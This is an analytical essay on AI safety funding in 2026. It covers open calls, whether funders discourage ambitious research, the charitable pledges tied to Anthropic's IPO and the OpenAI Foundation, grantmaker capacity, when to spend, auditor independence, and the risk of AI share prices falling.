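An open call is a fairly cheap way to test whether other funders have missed an area. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that others missed the area, a 50% chance that the area is poor, and a 20% chance that it lacks people. Suppose also that a call has a 60% chance of attracting good proposals if others missed the area, and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance that others missed it then rises to 72% if good proposals arrive and falls to 16% if none do.

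A funder can't tell from a failed call whether the idea is bad or the people are missing. In this example, a bad idea is still two and a half times as likely as a lack of people after the call fails. To find out which it is, the funder would have to ask experts, or raise the pay and see whether better teams apply.

Open Philanthropy admits that it missed technical safety research in 2024, which is the clearest case of a large funder missing an area. But better AI models had made this research more useful, so a funder that found it unpromising in 2022 may have been right at the time and wrong two years later. Funders therefore need to reconsider areas they have rejected.

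People were probably scarce too, since Open Philanthropy's technical team found few excellent projects ready to fund. Sometimes the right person had already applied with a smaller plan, as Jason Gross had before he co-founded Theorem. In the funder's records, his first application would have looked like a small request for computing costs.

The three explanations are harder to separate for some of the subjects Foresight funds, such as nanotechnology and brain emulation. Other AI safety funders may never have looked closely at these subjects, or may have doubted that the research could produce anything before transformative AI arrives. Foresight partly answers that doubt by favouring projects that can reach concrete milestones within one to three years. If several of these projects reach their milestones, other funders will have a reason to reconsider.

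### Does funding discourage ambition?

Researchers also disagree about whether funders neglect ambitious work or are right to be wary of it. Dan Braun, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wished the typical AI safety researcher would attempt much harder problems, and he wrote that jobs and funding were biased against doing so (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, 2026). He was writing mainly to thank people whose risky projects had failed or hadn't yet succeeded.

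Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that he would need examples to tell whether he agreed. He was glad people had pursued ARC's ambitious theoretical research. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain exactly how a neural network computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field because the people doing it could have worked on something better. He suspected its ambitious spirit had made the research worse, and he wished researchers had turned to practical uses earlier or been much more careful about claiming progress. He had trouble thinking of ambitious directions that needed more encouragement.

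Braun then named some ambitious work he considered valuable: parts of interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals), and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that resembles the brain. Compared with Shlegeris, he thought ambitious work had a larger advantage in expected value over incremental work. Both men have a stake in this comparison, since Braun works on interpretability and Shlegeris's organization, Redwood, does more immediately practical research.

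Braun's claim about money was narrower than his first post suggested. All the directions he named had some funding, and he didn't think grantmakers could easily remove the bias. He expected Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. For people in that position, how much a grant pays may matter more than whether they can get one.

Braun thought ambitious proposals were hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones and often come from people without an easily recognised record. Milestones also save money after a project has been funded. Suppose a four-year project costs $1 million a year and has a 10% chance of success. If a funder can't judge its progress until the end, the funder spends an average of $40 million per success. If a test after the first year would expose two thirds of the projects that will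 fail, the funder could stop those and continue with the remaining 40% of all projects. It would then spend an average of $2.2 million on each project it starts, or $22 million per success.

A project without milestones would therefore have to be nearly twice as valuable to be an equally good use of money, even if judging the proposal took no time. Some of the bias against ambitious research is a reasonable response to its cost. But funders that ask everyone for milestones, as Foresight does even though it seeks "high-risk, high-reward" projects, may still lose valuable research because the researchers can't provide them.

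Other fields have the same problem. Faherty (2026), in *New Science’s Report on the NSF*, argues that the US National Science Foundation favours overly conservative research. Faherty adds that there is no widely accepted, rigorous way to measure the quality of scientific output, which makes it hard to prove that a funder has chosen too cautiously.

Some people closer to AI safety work share Braun's concern. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a Manifund regrantor's support for a programme that applies ideas from other disciplines to AI. One reason was that the main technical funders had moved towards applied research and tests of AI models. *Returning to ARC*, by a researcher coming back to lead ARC's work, describes the organisation's agenda as an ambitious bet of a kind the safety community undervalues. Neither writer is neutral, but Coefficient's 2025 call set a higher bar for conceptual work,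 which fits their complaint.

Coefficient's later grants to Resolution and for Tsimerman's institute are evidence against this, and Braun acknowledged that Coefficient seemed to be trying to overcome the difficulty. But both grants went to eminent researchers, so Coefficient could rely on their reputations instead of milestones.

Expert reviewers could help lesser-known researchers get serious consideration, if funders can find enough reviewers. In 2019 Jan Kulveit thought that senior experts' time limited grantmaking more than anything else. Braun believes that leading interpretability researchers could now assess far more proposals than they are asked to, and expects the same to be true in other fields. If so, a funder could ask ten of these researchers to spend two hours each on an ambitious proposal, including some who, like Shlegeris, doubt the whole approach.

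## New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, a record for a new listing. Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised to give shares away. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the promised shares were worth about $262 billion, roughly 140 times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

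Nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety. The table lists the four sources separately. Its values for Anthropic are based on *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), adjusted to the same share price.

| Source | Value | Who decides how to spend it | When it can be spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | Anthropic | No timetable |
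| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $70bn | Mainly the employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | About $118bn | The seven founders | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130bn to $325bn | The Foundation | Now, as far as it can sell shares |

### Anthropic's own fund

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of Anthropic as of June 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Unlike a private foundation, an LLC doesn't have to give away a minimum each year or publish its grants. Anthropic has promised more information about how it will govern the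 fund.

The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half of a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund's present shares would then be worth $105 billion and the new ones more than $40 billion, so a 42% rise in the share price could double the fund's value. If the price fell, the fund would keep all its shares, but they would be worth less.

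The board can also decide to add nothing, and other shareholders have a reason to prefer that. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes a large non-cash expense that Anthropic reported to prospective investors. Weinberg presents this expense as the cost of the coming donations to shareholders.

AI safety may get little from the fund. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its example of the fund's work is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Three of its other recent commitments are mainly for purposes other than AI safety: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area.

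### Employees and founders

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company would add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate.

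Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, which would be until mid-May 2027. The restriction could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before then. The pledges and the match both rise and fall in value with the share price.

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Pollard values the pledges at $112 billion at the listing price, an average of $16 billion each. But the company's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares, though they can probably sell some after about 180 days. A founder could remove doubt about a pledge by irrevocably transferring shares to a charity.

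Anthropic's founders were interested in effective giving before they started the company. Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his own donation. This history makes large gifts to effective altruist causes likely, but those causes include global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

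### Why money can wait in donor-advised funds

A donor who puts shares in a donor-advised fund takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The donor has to give the shares before the tax year ends to get that year's deduction, but has no deadline for recommending grants. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but it has no such rule for individual donor-advised funds. An engineer with a demanding job may therefore donate shares in an afternoon and leave them in the fund for years.

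Some waiting is sensible, because a new donor may need time to learn about a field or may expect better projects later. The account also helps someone whose wealth is all in one company, because the fund can sell the shares without paying capital gains tax and invest in something safer. This protects the donation from a fall in Anthropic's share price before any working charity has received it.

A delay can still do a lot of harm in AI safety, where a dollar may do much less good in a few years than now. The same wait could do little harm in a cause where good opportunities don't disappear, such as an established health programme.

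### The OpenAI Foundation

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion. That implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the company, much less than it was seeking at the time. Days later, *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered its proposed valuation by $150 billion, to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation the stake would be worth $325 billion, $39 billion less than before the cut. OpenAI was still planning its own listing in October 2026, so the Foundation couldn't sell shares on a stock exchange.

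When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". OpenAI compared resilience to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect hospitals, banks and power grids from online attacks. Resilience overlaps with AI safety, but it would also include work such as better defences against AI-designed viruses, which would do nothing to stop a model from deceiving its developers. The Foundation chose Jacob Trefethen, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, to lead its life sciences work.

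Manifund expects the Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is less than 0.1% of a $325 billion stake. If the Foundation's three publicly named staff do all of this grantmaking, each will allocate about $42,000 per working hour, nearly twice the rate of Coefficient's technical team in 2025.

The Foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, so it could affect OpenAI's conduct far more directly than an ordinary donor, for example by choosing directors who insist on outside audits. That power also makes its grants to groups that examine OpenAI less independent than grants from a funder with no ties to the company.

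### How much could reach AI safety?

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Both projections cover giving to all causes, not just AI safety.

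80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by mid-2026, and that the field could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right. For that to happen, about 14% of her $37 billion would have to go to AI safety.

A more cautious calculation starts from the pledges. Suppose that Anthropic's employees give away 10% of their pool each year, the founders give 5% of theirs, and 10% of those donations go to AI safety. The field would get about $1.3 billion a year, 70% of what Manifund expects the main funders to give in 2026. It would get $260 million if 2% of the donations went to AI safety, and nearly $4 billion if 30% did. The donors' choice of cause therefore affects the total more than any plausible change in the share price.

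### Can a few dozen grantmakers spend it?

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) expected the 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon, and possibly several billion. If each can handle $25 million a year, the field would need 200 of them to spend $5 billion a year. Growing by half each year from 60, the profession would reach 200 in three years. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that limited grantmaking capacity could delay the new money for years.

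New donors don't each have to build a staff, though. Coefficient already advises dozens of AI safety funders, some of whom have billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Donors can also use Lightcone Commons, which they can join or leave without promising money in advance. Larger grants also help, since twenty the size of Resolution's would account for $3.2 billion, if twenty organisations could use that much.

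These solutions make it easier to spend money but may leave the same projects unfunded. If most new donors follow Coefficient's advice, a research direction that its staff misunderstand will still be hard to fund. Donors who rely on Lightcone's evaluators will get different opinions, but from a small group of people who mostly know one another.

Some Anthropic employees could correct this themselves, as Evan Hubinger did when he backed Timaeus through Manifund. They can judge technical proposals that a generalist would have to send to an expert, but they have little time. If 100 of them each gave 50 hours a year, they would add 5,000 hours, the equivalent of two or three full-time grantmakers. They would help most by spending those hours on proposals that only a specialist can judge.

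### Should present funders spend sooner?

Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants partly so that organisations will be large enough to use this money well when it arrives, though it says it doesn't know how much will come or when.

Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year and can't grow by more than half each year without losing quality. If Coefficient pays for that growth in 2027 and 2028, the organisation will spend $15 million and then $22.5 million. When new donors arrive in 2029, it can use $33.75 million. If Coefficient waits, the organisation can use only $15 million that year, however much the new donors offer. Coefficient would have paid $17.5 million more over two years so that the organisation could use nearly $19 million more in 2029 alone.

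The other argument concerns the value of the money itself. Suppose that doubling the field's budget halves the good done by the next dollar. If new donors raise annual spending from $1.85 billion in 2026 to $5 billion in 2029, a dollar will then do 37% as much good as it does now. A funder who saves a dollar at 5% interest will have $1.16, which will do 43% as much good as spending the dollar today. If the new money never comes and the field's budget stays the same, the saved dollar will do 116% as much. With a probability p that the new money arrives, a funder should spend now if

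0.43p + 1.16(1 − p) < 1

This holds when p is above about 22%, so on these assumptions current funders should spend sooner even if they think the new money probably won't come.

The calculation leaves out the risk to staff. An organisation that doubles its staff in the hope of later donations may have to dismiss half of them, as some groups found after FTX failed. The calculation also assumes that today's extra grants are nearly as good as the existing ones. Coefficient partly answers this by saying that it doesn't think every organisation should grow, and that it chooses impact over moving money when the two conflict. Funders can also pay for expenses that are easy to stop, such as computing power, before they pay for permanent posts.

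How urgently Coefficient should act also depends on when transformative AI arrives. One of its teams works out what to do if it arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. Coefficient thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if AI developed slowly. But slower development would weaken the case for rushing, since organisations would have more time to grow and donors more time to learn.

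### Will AI wealth pay for critics and auditors?

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that seeks support for AI safeguards from both US parties. This is more than twice what Manifund's regrantors and BlueDot together expect to give that year. The donation shows that Anthropic will support some regulation of its own industry. But a company can favour rules that it already mostly follows, or that cost its rivals more, and still oppose a halt to its work.

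Campaigns won't be able to get most of Anthropic's charitable money. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, although an LLC could legally pay for both. Donor-advised funds generally can't pay for lobbying either. Campaigns would have to ask founders and employees for money they haven't already set aside for charity.

Some supporters of a halt to AI development expect the new money to leave them worse off. They think Anthropic's donors will assume that researchers can solve alignment within a few years with help from more capable models, and that research reduces the danger more than regulation or protest does. If these donors come to dominate the field, people who consider Anthropic as reckless as its rivals may find it hard to get jobs or grants.

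Financial self-interest is probably only part of the problem. Suppose an employee has $10 million in Anthropic shares, and giving to a campaign has a one in a thousand chance of halving the company's value. The employee would lose $5,000 on average, which wouldn't deter someone willing to donate $200,000. A founder with $4 billion left after the pledge would lose $2 million on average, and the founder's charities would lose another $8 million. Employees' views probably matter too, because people who think nobody should build such powerful models are unlikely to work at Anthropic. Employees who sell their shares may still hold the same views, even though they no longer have a financial interest.

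The best reply to this worry is that other donors can adjust their grants. If Anthropic's staff pay for technical research, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can spend less on it and more on work that Anthropic's staff avoid. Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, was an early investor in Anthropic, yet SFF supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Some large donors also made their money elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause, had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum.

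This adjustment won't happen automatically. Good Ventures can't pay for lobbying, and a funder can't safely leave a field until it notices that someone else is covering it. Donors could make this easier by publishing their grants by subject, as Manifund does for its regrants.

Auditors have a different problem, because their work depends on people believing they are independent. The critic Bass (2026) argues that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll" and can't judge the company fairly. By his account, Good Ventures supports METR's funders and owns Anthropic shares, so METR's money depends on Anthropic's success.

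A funder that owns shares in the company being audited has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, but this doesn't show that the funder asked for one or that the auditor changed a finding. If the funder also wants to prevent a catastrophe, it has a strong reason to want accurate audits. Still, the public can't see a funder's motives, and even a careful auditor may lose credibility if most of its money comes from people who own shares in the company it examines.

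An endowment would reduce this dependence. An auditor that received $500 million, immediately sold any shares and spent 4% a year would have $20 million annually and wouldn't need to please its donors again. But donors could no longer cut off funding if the auditor did poor work, so endowments suit groups with long track records better than new ones. Auditors could also refuse money from anyone employed by a company they examine, but would then depend more on the few remaining large donors.

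A conservative think tank may find a grant from Anthropic's founders as politically awkward as one from Coefficient. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and that a former White House official mocked Amodei's 2010 post for comparing the deaths of infants and adults. More money from such donors won't help these groups much, even if every donor is willing to support them.

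### What happens if AI share prices fall?

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. TechCrunch had estimated the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $156 billion when the price was about $95. At $87.64, they were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

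In October 2026 Austin Chen of Manifund asked several people who know the field how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He published the answers in November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). One person, though optimistic about these companies, had the instinct that the chance was "not that low". This person said that Claude estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher if anything.

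After an 80% fall, the $262 billion promised by Anthropic, its staff and its founders would be worth about $52 billion, and the founders might delay or revoke their pledges. Existing funders would lose money at the same time. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic early, are heavily exposed to AI. When Meta's share price fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk. A fall in AI shares could affect Coefficient, SFF and the new donors together, so a grantee funded by all of them would be less secure than it looks.

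The possibility of a crash also affects whether to spend sooner. Suppose a crash would halve the field's budget, so that each saved dollar did twice as much good as one spent today, or 2.32 times as much with interest. If the new money arrives unless there is a crash, spending now is still better unless the chance of a crash is above about 30%. At Claude's estimate of 10%, a saved dollar would do only 62% as much good on average as one spent today. Funders can accept most of Coefficient's argument and still keep a reserve, because the first few million dollars spent after a crash would do the most good, when sound organisations were about to close.

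One person who replied to Chen thought a crash might matter less because "funding is worth much less in that world". If AI companies lost their value because progress had stalled, the most serious dangers would probably be further away, and researchers would have more time. This is the best reply to the worry about share prices, since the money would disappear mainly when it was less needed.

But share prices can fall for other reasons. Chen agreed that a crash would probably make rapid self-improvement by AI less imminent, but he suggested that the US government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival. Price competition or a lawsuit could also ruin one company's shareholders while the technology kept advancing. In those cases AI safety groups would lose much of their money and still have as much work to do.

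Donors can protect themselves against this by selling shares. The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) reports that wealth advisers hear worries about a bubble in nearly every meeting with staff at leading AI companies, and that employees are diversifying. Individuals can sell quickly once the restrictions end, but the Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, equal to 86% of the number Anthropic sold in its entire listing, and selling them quickly would push the price down. Organisations that expect money from the fund should therefore plan for a wide range of amounts. Those that a donor has already promised shares can ask the donor to sell early and hold the grant in cash.
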